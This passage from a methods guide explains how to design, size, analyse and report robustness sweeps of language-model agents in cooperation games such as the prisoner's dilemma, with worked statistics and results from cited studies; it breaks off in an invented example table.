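Training used to make sweeps over such games slow. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) implemented nine of the games in *SocialJax*, which runs on graphics processors. A billion steps of Coins take under three hours, compared with about 150 hours or more in the older Melting Pot. They also varied the incentives by making agents share their rewards. At a ratio of 0.5, a point earned by another agent is worth half as much to an agent as a point of its own. The table shows mean returns after training at each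 ratio.

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Under the usual rules of Coins, an agent that takes the other agent's coin gains 1 point and the other loses 2. An agent therefore gains nothing overall by taking it once the other's reward counts half as much as its own (a ratio of 0.5), and returns level off at that ratio. In Clean Up, agents must clean a river before apples will grow. Full sharing, which gives every agent the same reward, removes the conflict of interest, but returns in Clean Up were lower than at 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that when rewards are identical, an agent can hardly tell which of its own actions helped.

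Returns alone do not measure cooperation, so SocialJax has a separate measure for each game. In Harvest, it is the number of apples left on the map. This measure works for agents that try to collect apples, but agents trained to be extremely altruistic may leave every apple unpicked, which gives a high score and a poor outcome for everyone. A sweep should report both the returns and the cooperation measure.

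### Training seeds and retuned settings

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds can produce different agents, because the seed determines the starting policy and the exploration. Testing one trained pair for a thousand episodes measures that pair precisely but gives little information about other pairs trained under the same condition, so each training run should count as one independent observation. In Clean Up, the mean returns at ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 differ by 470, with standard deviations of 340 and 410. With five runs per condition, the standard error of that difference would be about 240, too large to rank the two ratios confidently. Altmann and colleagues used 20 runs per condition, which is a better standard.

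A report of a sweep should also say whether the experimenter, in each condition, tested an existing agent, retrained it with the old settings, or retrained it after choosing new ones. The settings include the step size, any normalisation, the discount factor, the amount of training and every added incentive. For MATE, multiplying the payoffs by ten while keeping the token the same tests whether the method still works. Multiplying the token by ten as well tests the program, because with normalised returns the learning problem is then the same as before. A difference larger than the variation between seeds then means that some other fixed number is affecting the result.

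## Designing a robustness sweep

An experimenter who varies several features of the game has to decide which combinations to run, how many games to run for each, and how to handle the parts of the prompt that are not supposed to matter. These decisions are easiest to defend if the experimenter starts by writing the claim, then moves on to listing the changes and their predicted effects, choosing the levels, choosing how to combine them, fixing everything else, running a pilot and registering the plan. The claim comes first because someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a claim that fits them.

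### A claim and five features

A testable claim about cooperation specifies the agents, the measure, the conditions and a tolerance, which is the largest change in the measure that the claim allows. An example is "When cooperation is risk-dominant, two copies of this model cooperate in at least 70 per cent of first rounds, and rescaling the payoffs changes that rate by no more than 10 percentage points." "This model is cooperative" is not testable because it doesn't specify when, with whom or how often the model cooperates.

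Varying the five features in the table could test this claim and its limits. The payoffs are again R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x. Any change of scale also has to apply to the payoffs for E, the extra action that hurts both players.

| Feature | Levels | Prediction for a self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff scale | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 100 | No change |
| Cost of cooperating, x | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Less cooperation as x rises |
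| Length | One round; ten announced rounds; stopping probability 0.1; stopping probability 0.8 | Most cooperation at 0.1 |
| Actions | Cooperate and defect; the same with E at −2 each; the same with E at −4 each | Only E at −2 can support cooperation before a known end |
| Opponents | A copy; a different model; fixed programs | No change in the first round |

### One feature at a time or every combination

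The smallest plan starts from a baseline and changes one feature at a time. With these levels, it needs 15 cells (combinations of levels): the baseline and 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 14 single changes. Kundu and colleagues used this approach with their similarity scores to avoid "a combinatorial explosion of experiments".

Such a plan misses interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. Theory predicts one between the first two incentives in the table. Whether cooperation is risk-dominant depends on the cost and the stopping probability together:

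| Cost, x | Stopping probability 0.1 | Stopping probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No |
| 9 | No | No |

Shortening the game should have little effect if the baseline has x = 1 or x = 9, and an experimenter might conclude that future rounds don't affect the model's choices. The same model should respond strongly if the baseline has x = 5.

Interactions between factors are also large in practice. In the balanced design of Han and colleagues, payoff scale by itself accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in cooperation between combinations of model, language and scale, while differences in how models responded to scale accounted for 18 per cent. Kundu and colleagues found that the model Gemma almost stopped cooperating when the prompt said how "different" the players were instead of how "similar". Gemma also cooperated at much lower similarity scores when cooperation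 brought larger benefits. They never made both changes together, so we don't know whether larger benefits would have restored Gemma's cooperation under the "different" wording.

Crossing all features, which statisticians call a full factorial design, reveals every interaction. Here it takes 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 cells, or 28,800 dyads at 40 per cell. If every game lasted ten rounds, the sweep would cost about 53 dollars for GPT-5.4 Nano, 490 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 965 for Grok 4.20 at the list prices that Han and colleagues report. The actual cost would be lower because two of the four length conditions have very short games. The full crossing may therefore be the simplest choice for a small model that answers with a letter. But the models of Han and colleagues produced only about two tokens per move. A model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each move could produce up to 288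 million tokens in this sweep, which would cost up to 2,880 dollars at 10 dollars per million.

### Cutting the 720 cells

In the one-round condition, the agent decides before seeing any of its opponent's moves. If the prompt also describes every opponent in the same words, the agent receives identical text for all three opponent pools, so one pool is enough and the sweep needs 120 fewer cells.

A screening stage saves far more. It uses only two well-separated levels of each feature, for example scales of 0.01 and 1, costs of 2 and 9, and stopping probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. Five features at two levels each make 32 cells, and a fractional design runs only some of them. A good choice is the 16 cells that differ from the baseline in zero, two or four features. Each feature is then at its changed level in eight cells and at its baseline level in the other eight, and every other feature is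 split evenly within both groups. The difference between the two group averages estimates the feature's effect.

Running these 16 cells takes about as much work as running the 15 cells of the one-at-a-time plan, and it also gives estimates for all ten pairs of features. However, some effects become indistinguishable. For instance, the interaction between scale and cost produces the same pattern in these cells as a three-way interaction between length, actions and opponents. An experimenter who attributes the pattern to the pair is assuming that the three-way interaction is small. Han and colleagues' data partly support this assumption, since three-way interaction and noise together made up 9 per cent of the variation, but their three features were model, language and scale.

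Suppose the screening shows that cost, length and opponents matter but scale and actions do not. The second stage then crosses all levels of those three features, which takes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cells. Together, the two stages use 76 cells and 3,040 dyads, about a tenth of the full crossing.

Screening with two levels can't detect an effect that appears only between or beyond them. A comparison of scales 0.01 and 1 would have missed Grok's dips in cooperation at 0.5 and 100. As a safeguard, the experimenter can pick 30 of the skipped cells at random, predict their cooperation rates from the cells already run, and run them. Large prediction errors mean the screening discarded something important.

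In a balanced subset of the original 720 cells, every pair of levels from any two features would occur equally often. The number of cells would then have to be divisible by 16 (4 scales × 4 lengths), by 20 (4 scales × 5 costs) and by 9 (3 action sets × 3 pools). The smallest such number is 720, so only the full set is balanced. If every feature had four levels, 16 cells would be enough for this kind of balance, although so small a set would mix up the effects of single features with interactions between pairs. It is therefore worth considering the number of levels before fixing them.

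### How many dyads a cell needs

Forty dyads of ten rounds contain 800 decisions. If these were independent, a cooperation rate near 50 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. But the decisions in a dyad resemble one another. If the correlation between two decisions in the same dyad is ρ and each dyad has m decisions, the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is

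total decisions / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, so 800 decisions give about as much information as 49 independent ones. The margin of error is then 14 percentage points.

| Correlation within a dyad | Equivalent independent decisions in 40 dyads | Margin, in points | Dyads for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 167 | 7.6 | 93 |
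| 0.5 | 76 | 11.2 | 202 |
| 0.8 | 49 | 13.9 | 312 |

At a correlation of 0.8 between rounds played by the same dyad, doubling the number of rounds raises the equivalent number of independent observations only from 49.4 to 49.7, while doubling the number of dyads doubles it.

Han and colleagues' published confidence intervals imply correlations of roughly 0.2 for Claude and 0.5 for Grok. These figures pool several languages and personas, so they are only a rough guide to a single cell. If two copies of a model settle into permanent cooperation or permanent defection, their correlation would be close to 1. For planning, 0.8 is a cautious assumption, and an estimate from a pilot can replace it.

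Comparing two cells takes more data than measuring one. With 40 dyads in each cell and a correlation of 0.8, an experimenter has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 28 points. The same chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 318 dyads per cell. This is another reason to prefer the 16-cell screening design, which estimates each effect by comparing 320 dyads with 320, giving a margin of error of about 7 points. A one-at-a-time comparison of 40 dyads with 40 has a margin of about 20 points.

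First-round choices avoid the problem of correlated decisions, since neither player has yet seen the other's choices. Forty dyads of copies give 80 independent first-round choices and a margin of error of 11 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin from all 800 decisions at a correlation of 0.8. The choices are independent only if the model's replies involve chance. At a temperature of zero, 40 runs of the same prompt give nearly identical results.

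### The same game in different words

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results change when only the game's presentation changes. Pairs of identical models played ten announced rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each condition had 30 runs. Every model received a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, study the opponent for exploitable patterns, adjust its strategy to gain an advantage and stay competitive. The persona was written as two sentences, a bulleted list or a small table.

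In separate conditions, Ye and colleagues changed how the prompt described the game. In a moral version, they called the actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". In a risk version, they described cooperation as safer but vulnerable and defection as riskier. They also wrote the record of past rounds as sentences instead of a table. The next table shows the resulting changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

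| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: sentences to bullet points | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: sentences to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Game: standard to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
| Game: standard to risk wording | +4.7 | +3.3 | −7.5 | −6.7 |
| History: table to sentences | −6.2 | +0.2 | +9.0 | +0.5 |

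GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 per cent of decisions when the persona was written as sentences, 97 per cent when it was a table and 23 per cent when it was bullet points. The wording also differs. "Stay strategic and competitive" has its own line in the bullet points, while the sentences mention competitiveness only in passing. But the table contains nearly the same phrases as the bullet points, so the layout must account for most of the effect on GPT-5.2. Gemini cooperated about 36 percentage points less with either the table or the bullet points than with the sentences, so the phrases those two versions share could be responsible for its drop.

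The wording of the game and the format of the history had smaller effects, and none of Gemini's changes in those rows was statistically significant. The risk version also misdescribes the game, because defection is the safer choice. Defecting always earns at least 1 point, while cooperating can earn 0.

Even the baseline varied between experiments. In the persona experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time when the persona was written in sentences. In the wording experiment it was given the same persona, but it can't have cooperated more than 81 per cent of the time under the standard wording, because the moral wording raised its rate by 19 points. The rates probably differed because the two experiments used slightly different standard descriptions of the same game.

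Ye and colleagues also tested the personas against four programs: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and one that chose at random. Changing the persona from sentences to a table moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 59 points against the programs, but by only 1 point against a copy of itself. Two copies that both start by cooperating may never reach a situation where the two versions of the persona lead to different choices. A sweep that varied the layout only in self-play would have found almost no effect from the table. Changing to bullet points had a larger effect in self-play, moving the rate by 75 points against a copy and 27 against the programs. Ye and colleagues emphasise that interaction between models can amplify the effect of a small change, but their table results show that it can also hide the effect. The prompts stated whether the opponent was a fixed policy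 or another model, so part of either difference may come from that statement.

Every version of the persona included an instruction to look for weaknesses to exploit, so the experiment can't show how much layout matters in a prompt with no persona.

### What to fix and what to vary

A robustness sweep should hold fixed the features that the claim names and vary the features across which the claim is supposed to hold. If the claim is about a model in general, a single prompt wording is a sample of one. Suppose the true cooperation rates under different reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of 20 points. An experiment with one wording will typically be off by about 20 points, however many dyads it uses. Dividing the same 40 dyads among five wordings reduces that error to about 9 points. Every cell should use the same five wordings, so that the choice of wordings can't cause a difference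 between cells.

Other parts of the set-up need similar decisions.

- *Language.* At the baseline scale, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 44 per cent of decisions in English and 26 per cent in Vietnamese, in the data of Han and colleagues. A claim based on English prompts should say so. If the sweep includes several languages, a second translator should check that each version states the same goal.
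- *Option labels.* In the same experiment, Option A was always the defection, so a habit of choosing the first option would have counted as defecting. Swapping the labels in half of the dyads removes this bias from the average.
- *Number format.* Han and colleagues tried writing the payoffs with three decimal places instead of two for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its cooperation rate changed by about 1 point. One format is probably enough for that model.
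- *Persona.* The safest baseline has none. If the application requires one, the sweep should include at least two layouts.
- *Memory.* The number of past rounds in the prompt should stay fixed unless it is under test, and so should their format.
- *Reasoning effort.* Kundu and colleagues tested Gemini at four settings and found the same overall pattern at each, but the model switched from defection to cooperation more abruptly when it reasoned longer. A cell near the switching point could change a good deal.

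Companies sometimes update the model behind a name, so the model may change during the experiment. Using a name that includes a date usually prevents this, but two of the six names that Han and colleagues used had no date. Running the cells in random order prevents an update from coinciding with one condition, and repeating the baseline at the end gives some idea of drift. When Han and colleagues repeated four of Gemini's scales, the cooperation rates differed from the originals by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

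Software errors can also be mistaken for agents' behaviour. Han and colleagues' program produced no results unless every cell had exactly 40 dyads and the recorded points matched the cell's intended scale. Another check compared each prompt with its template byte by byte, because saving a file in the wrong encoding can silently garble Arabic, Chinese or Vietnamese text.

### Checking that the agent understands the payoffs

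A pilot of perhaps ten varied cells with ten dyads each is enough to find most faults in the prompt, estimate the correlation within dyads and predict the cost. Its results should not enter the main analysis.

The pilot can also show how the models interpret the instructions. Kundu and colleagues first told their models, "you are X% similar to your opponent." The models' written reasoning showed at least three incompatible readings: a general likeness, a chance that the two answers were correlated, and a chance that both came from the same distribution. Kundu and colleagues rewrote the sentence until one reading predominated. Choosing a prompt for clarity is much safer than choosing it for the cooperation rate it produces.

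The experimenter needs to ask direct questions to check that the model understands the game. For each payoff table, the experimenter can ask how many points each player gets in each of the four outcomes, and which action earns more when the other player cooperates and when the other player defects. In games with a random ending, the experimenter should also ask for the chance of a further round. These questions belong in a separate conversation with the same instructions, because answering them could change how the model then plays.

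If a model answers questions about the payoffs correctly at a scale of 1 but wrongly at 0.01, misreading is a plausible cause of any scale effect. If it answers correctly at both scales, misreading is probably not the cause. Correct answers still do not prove that the model uses the payoffs when it plays, especially if it replies with a single letter and has no room to reason first. The main results should include the cells in which the model failed the questions, and a second analysis should exclude them.

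Game records can't replace these comprehension questions. Han and colleagues found that a player's points correlated strongly with its opponent's cooperation (0.92) and hardly at all with its own (−0.02). They present this as a check that the program awarded points as intended, and say explicitly that it is not a test of comprehension. A player that chose at random without reading the payoff table would also score better when its opponent cooperated.

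The models' reasoning can reveal misunderstandings that the questions don't detect. When Kundu and colleagues gave models only a ranking of the outcomes, the models usually made up payoff numbers and calculated with them.

### Unreadable answers

Some replies contain no action that a program can recognise. Ye and colleagues asked once more and, if that failed, recorded a defection, much as Han and colleagues did. This rule directly lowers the recorded cooperation rate. If a model cooperates in 80 per cent of its readable replies, the recorded rate is 79 per cent when 1 per cent of replies are unreadable and 68 per cent when 15 per cent are. A change of format that only made replies harder to read could therefore look like an 11-point fall in cooperation. Ye and colleagues do not report how often they applied the rule in each condition, although unreadable replies alone are unlikely to explain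 a gap as large as 75 points.

Repeated games make the error larger, because the false defection enters the record that both players see. Suppose two players use grim trigger and would cooperate in every round, but the program misreads 2 per cent of replies as defections. Each false defection makes the other player defect for the rest of the game, so the average recorded cooperation rate over ten rounds falls to 84 per cent. The 2 per cent limit that Han and colleagues set for such replies is therefore less reassuring when a model retaliates.

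The rule can only lower the cooperation rate for the misread decision itself, but it may raise or lower cooperation in later decisions. In Han and colleagues' data, Qwen cooperated more often after its partner had defected than after its partner had cooperated, so wrongly recording a defection by its partner might have made Qwen more likely to cooperate later. The rule did not affect Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, since its records show that all 40,000 replies were readable at the first attempt. Han and colleagues did not keep these records for the other models.

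A better rule is to ask again a fixed number of times and, if that fails, to stop the game and mark it as incomplete. The experimenter should report the number of incomplete games in every cell, since leaving them out can bias the results too. For first-round choices, counting all unreadable replies as cooperation and then all as defection gives the full range of possible rates. The experimenter should also have someone read a sample of the unreadable replies to separate refusals to betray the other player, which are evidence about the model, from replies that merely ran out of space.

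### Registering the plan

Registering a plan means depositing a dated copy where the experimenter cannot alter it, before the main runs begin. The plan should contain the claim and tolerance, the cells, the number of dyads, the exact prompts, the program that reads the replies, the rule for incomplete games and the comparisons that will decide the result. It should also list which cells to drop first if money runs short.

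Ye and colleagues propose a form for planning such a sweep, the Social Simulation Audit Card. Before looking at any results, the researcher records what will vary, what will stay fixed, and how much the outcome may change before the claim fails. The researcher also separates changes that have a meaningful counterpart in the situation under study, such as reframing a choice, from those that don't, such as adding bullet points.

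Ye and colleagues lacked some of these criteria when they applied the card to their own experiments. They could not say whether the 6-point effect of the history format on GPT-5.2 undermined the claim that the model cooperates stably, because they had not specified a tolerance. In their second experiment, they simulated 100 social-media users to test whether an echo chamber formed. The verdict was "inconclusive" because they had measured changes in the strength of the pattern without defining how strong it had to be to count as an echo chamber.

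When a plan changes, readers need to know whether the results prompted the change. Han and colleagues reported their sixth model separately because it was a preview version that others might not be able to use later. They say they based this decision on the preview label, not on the results, and they publish the model's results in full, including one trend that ran opposite to the trend in the other five models.

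## Analysing and reporting the results

A finished sweep gives a table in which each cell shows a cooperation rate based on a limited number of games. Chance alone will make these rates differ, even if the agent behaves the same way in every cell.

### The highest rate minus the lowest

Suppose a model plays 200 games at each of ten payoff scales, and the scale has no effect. If the cooperation rates of single dyads have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible when many games settle into nearly constant cooperation or defection, the average at each scale has a standard error of 0.4/√200 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such averages differ by 3.078 standard errors on average (a constant listed in O'Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants*), so the expected gap between them is 8.7 points. About one sweep in twenty would show a gap of nearly 13 points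 or more.

The gap between the highest and lowest averages can't be negative, so its confidence interval will almost always lie above zero, whether or not anything changed. Han and colleagues report an interval of 6.2 to 13.5 points for Claude's 8.1-point gap. The estimate is near the bottom of the interval because resampling adds noise to each average, which tends to widen the gap.

A permutation test estimates how easily chance alone could produce the observed gap in cooperation between scales. The experimenter shuffles the scale labels among the 2,000 dyads, which breaks any link between scale and cooperation, and recalculates the gap. After many shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one. With 2,000 shuffles, Han and colleagues obtained p = 0.0025 for Claude and p = 0.0005 for each of the other four models, which is the smallest p-value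 that 2,000 shuffles can give.

When the scale labels are shuffled, both players in a dyad must get the same label. Shuffling the players separately would split dyads across scales and make the shuffled gaps too small. If the same personas and random seeds recur at every scale, a stricter test shuffles the labels only within each matched set of ten games. Claude's result remained significant under this test (p = 0.0019).

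Permutation tests also show when there is too little data to support a conclusion. The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study reported that models good at one kind of strategic game were bad at another. After they removed unusable replies, only four models had valid scores in both games. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24 = 0.083. They withdrew the claim because their data could not settle the question.

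### Resampling whole dyads

The bootstrap is the usual way to get a confidence interval for a cooperation rate. From a cell with 200 dyads, a program draws 200 dyads at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their cooperation rate. It does this one or two thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of these rates form the interval. Each draw keeps both players and all rounds of a game together, so the interval accounts for how decisions within a game depend on each other.

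The bootstrap fails when every dyad in a cell gives the same result, as often happens with recent models. If all 40 dyads cooperate throughout, every resample does too, and the interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent. But even if 7 per cent of all such games included a defection, a sample of 40 would contain none about one time in twenty. The experimenter should therefore replace the bootstrap interval with an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the share of games that include a defection.

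Resampling dyads covers only the uncertainty from playing more games with the same prompts. If a cell uses five wordings and the claim is about reasonable wordings in general, the paper should report the rate for each wording beside the average, because five wordings are too few to estimate reliably how much the rate varies between wordings.

### Averages that describe no model

In this invented example, two models react strongly to payoff scale, in opposite directions.

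| Cooperation rate, per cent | Scale 0.01 | Scale 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The average is flat. More games would narrow the interval around 50 per cent without making it a better description of either model.

Variance decomposition can reveal the problem. It divides the variation between cells into a part for each feature alone and a part for each interaction. Here the two models have the same average and so do the two scales, so the interaction between model and scale accounts for all the variation. In the data of Han and colleagues, differences between the models' overall rates accounted for 45 per cent of the variation. Payoff scale alone accounted for 6 per cent, which came mostly from Grok. Without Grok, that share fell to 0.9 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Each of the other four models still responded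 to scale, however, so "Payoff scale has a small effect on language models" would be a poor summary.

A factor that explains little of the variance can still have an important effect. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models safety tests both directly and through scaffolds, programs that call a model several times and combine its answers. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of test explained 15.1 per cent. Yet one scaffold, which splits each question into sub-tasks, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. Both results can hold because each answer is either safe or unsafe, and answers vary a great deal under any scaffold.

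The models also differed in ways that the 7.3-point average doesn't show. On questions that tested whether a model would simply agree with the user, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The shares also depend on the levels in the sweep. A wider range of payoff scales would probably give scale a larger share, so percentages from sweeps with different levels aren't comparable.

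Some sweeps have too little data per cell to interpret any cell alone. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) varied 14 features of a game with human players across 360 conditions and ran each condition once. This design is efficient for estimating how features interact, but the highest and lowest results in such a design are largely due to luck.

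### "No significant difference" is not robustness

Suppose multiplying the payoffs by 100 lowers a model's cooperation rate from 60 to 56 per cent, with 200 dyads and a standard deviation of 0.4 at each scale. The standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √(2/200) = 0.04, or 4 points. The drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.32), but this doesn't show that the model is robust to scale. The 90 per cent interval for the change runs from about −11 to +3 points, so if the claim of robustness allows a change of at most 10 points, the data don't rule out a larger one. A smaller experiment would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so treating a non-significant result as evidence of robustness would reward experimenters for collecting less data.

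An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The experimenter assumes that the change is at least as large as the tolerance, then checks whether the data rule this out. The standard version, which Schuirmann described in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests. Here the null hypothesis is a drop of 10 points or more in one test and a rise of 10 points or more in the other, each tested at the 5 per cent level. The experimenter can claim equivalence only after rejecting both hypotheses, which happens when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −10 and +10. The data easily rule out a large rise, but they do not rule out a large drop, because the observed drop is only 1.5 standard errors from −10 (p = 0.07).

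The table shows how the verdict depends on the amount of data and the size of the change.

| Dyads per scale | Observed change | 90% interval | Is there a change? | Is it smaller than 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4 | −10.6 to +2.6 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 400 | −4 | −8.7 to +0.7 | Not shown | Yes |
| 1,600 | −4 | −6.3 to −1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | −15 | −21.6 to −8.4 | Yes | Not shown |
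| 200 | −20 | −26.6 to −13.4 | Yes | No |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model alters its answers, registered the rule in advance: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". The case in the third row, a real but small change, is common in large experiments. Gringras found that one scaffold changed measured safety by −0.8 points, a statistically significant change that was within the registered tolerance of 2 points. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, four models had detectably different scores in the two languages, but the differences were less than 5 points, within a 10-point tolerance.

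Researchers must set the tolerance before they know the results, and they must justify it. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes to the tolerance could reverse many verdicts. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also reported the results for 3 and 7. In a cooperation sweep, the tolerance could be the smallest change that would lead someone to choose a different model.

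Equivalence should be tested separately for each model. Models A and B above change by +60 and −60 points, so their average change is zero and would pass an equivalence test at any tolerance, given enough games. Reports of equivalence should also state the baseline, because two scales that are each within 10 points of scale 1 can differ from each other by nearly 20.

### Many comparisons

Comparing nine scales with a baseline in each of five models takes 45 tests. If scale had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 90 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. One remedy is to test all nine comparisons for a model together, as Han and colleagues did, which leaves one test per model.

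Holm's method can then correct for the number of models. Suppose four models give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The smallest must be below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next below 0.05/3 = 0.017, and the next below 0.05/2 = 0.025. The third value is above its limit, so the procedure stops there and only the first two models count as having changed, although three of the p-values are below 0.05.

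A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If a model must be equivalent to its baseline at all nine scales, testing more scales makes it harder to pass by luck. The correction matters when one success among many tests would support the claim.

### Specification curves

After the games are over, the experimenter must still choose whether to analyse only first rounds or all rounds, and whether to include cells in which the model misunderstood the payoffs. An experimenter who tries several versions of the analysis may unintentionally settle on the one that favours the claim.

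Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016 to address this problem. Researchers using it run their analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Simonsohn and colleagues' specification-curve analysis, published in 2020, arranges the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. *IPMAN* (2026), which reviews these methods, also describes a related one, Leamer's extreme bounds analysis of 1983, which looks for the smallest and largest estimates.

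For a cooperation sweep, the estimate might be how much first-round cooperation falls when the cost of cooperating, x, rises from 2 to 9. Four payoff scales, five wordings, two orders of the options and two rules for misunderstood cells give 4 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 80 estimates. If the 20 smallest effects all come from a scale of 0.01, readers will see this at once from the marks under the curve. When there are many choices, the plot can show only the most important ones. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) marks only the three that most often overturned a result.

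A single specification curve should include only choices that leave the research question unchanged. Raising the cost from 2 to 5 and raising it from 2 to 9 test different incentives, so they need separate curves. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) adds that a multiverse should contain only analyses that someone is prepared to defend.

The share of estimates that agree depends on which scales are tested, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. If the effect disappears only at a scale of 0.01, 75 per cent of the 80 estimates show it. Adding three more ordinary scales would raise this to 86 per cent without changing the model's behaviour. According to *IPMAN*, scholars mostly favour using this kind of analysis to learn which choices matter, but the usual charts make that difficult.

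Gringras gives an example of a conclusion that depends on these choices. For a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, the main estimate was a 0.8-point fall in safety, but 74 per cent of 384 exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement. A reader who saw only one of these analyses would not know that the direction of the effect depended on the specification. By contrast, the scaffold that splits up questions had a significant effect in all 18 main specifications.

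### Two scores to keep apart

A sweep measures both invariance, which is how little behaviour changes when the incentives stay the same, and responsiveness, which is how much it changes when the incentives change. It would be a mistake to combine them into one robustness score, for example by averaging 100 minus the largest change under rescaling with the fall in cooperation between an easy and a hard version of the game.

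| Invented agent | Largest change under rescaling | Fall when cooperation becomes costly | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Follows incentives, but erratically | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The first agent ignores the payoffs, and the second reacts to their notation as much as to their meaning. Both score 50, as would an agent that tossed a coin for every move.

A higher responsiveness score means that an agent behaves more like a self-interested player, which isn't always better. A company might prefer an agent that keeps cooperating when it would gain more by not doing so, provided that others can't exploit it too badly. Invariance is easier to interpret, because few users would want an agent's conduct to depend on whether a price is in dollars or cents.

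The largest change under rescaling grows with sampling noise, so a model tested in 40 games per cell will look less invariant than the same model tested in 400. Responsiveness may not appear in first-round choices at all, as with GPT-4o's reaction to the cost of cooperating, so the responsiveness score should also cover at least one situation after a defection.

### Equal rates from different strategies

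In Han and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 41.5 per cent of its decisions and Qwen3 235B in 43.5 per cent, across all scales and languages combined. Despite these similar rates, the two models played very differently, as Qwen made the same choice in all ten rounds in 60 per cent of its games and Claude did so in only 9 per cent.

The models also reacted differently to their partners. Let p(CD) be the chance that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and define p(CC), p(DC) and p(DD) in the same way, with the agent's own move first. Then

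reciprocity = [p(CC) + p(DC)]/2 − [p(CD) + p(DD)]/2

persistence = [p(CC) + p(CD)]/2 − [p(DC) + p(DD)]/2.

Reciprocity is how much more often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is the same comparison for the agent's own last move. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. Claude had a reciprocity of 0.24 and a persistence of 0.29, while Qwen had −0.10 and 0.75. Some of Qwen's persistence comes from pooling the results from its two personas, because it played very differently under each.

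Han and colleagues warn against using p(CD) − p(DC) as a measure of reciprocity. This difference equals persistence minus reciprocity (see the formulas above), so an agent that reciprocates can appear not to if its tendency to repeat its own moves is stronger.

These differences matter more than the 2-point difference in cooperation to a buyer whose agent will meet strangers. A report should therefore give the overall cooperation rate together with the four conditional probabilities and the share of games that were all cooperation or all defection.

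### A reporting template

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that a claim should be no stronger than its tests support. A report can make this easy to check by listing what was tested, where the claim came closest to failing, and what remains unknown.

Technical failures should be reported separately because they can be mistaken for the agents' behaviour. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma, the model Kimi K2 often used up its text allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program therefore recorded 1,498 of its 1,920 moves as defections. This made cooperation across all models seem to decline to 76 per cent, although it stayed close to 90 per cent among valid replies. Removing the false defections afterwards doesn't fully repair such data, because the other players had already responded to them. In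 another of their games, a missing field in the records produced bluffing rates of exactly zero, when the true rates were between 58 and 67 per cent.

When an experiment has many cells, the worst result is usually due partly to bad luck, so the experimenter should repeat that cell with new games and report both results.

The following example is invented. Two models each played copies of themselves and were told that there was a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. The payoffs were R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, all multiplied by the scale. Each percentage comes from 200 pairs, or 400 first-round choices.

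| First-round cooperation, per cent | Scale 0.01 | Scale 1 | Scale 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model M** | | | |
| x = 2 | 76 | 92 | 90 |
| x = 7 | 58 | 66 | 68 |
| x = 9 | 37 | 35 | 38 |
| **Model N** | | | |
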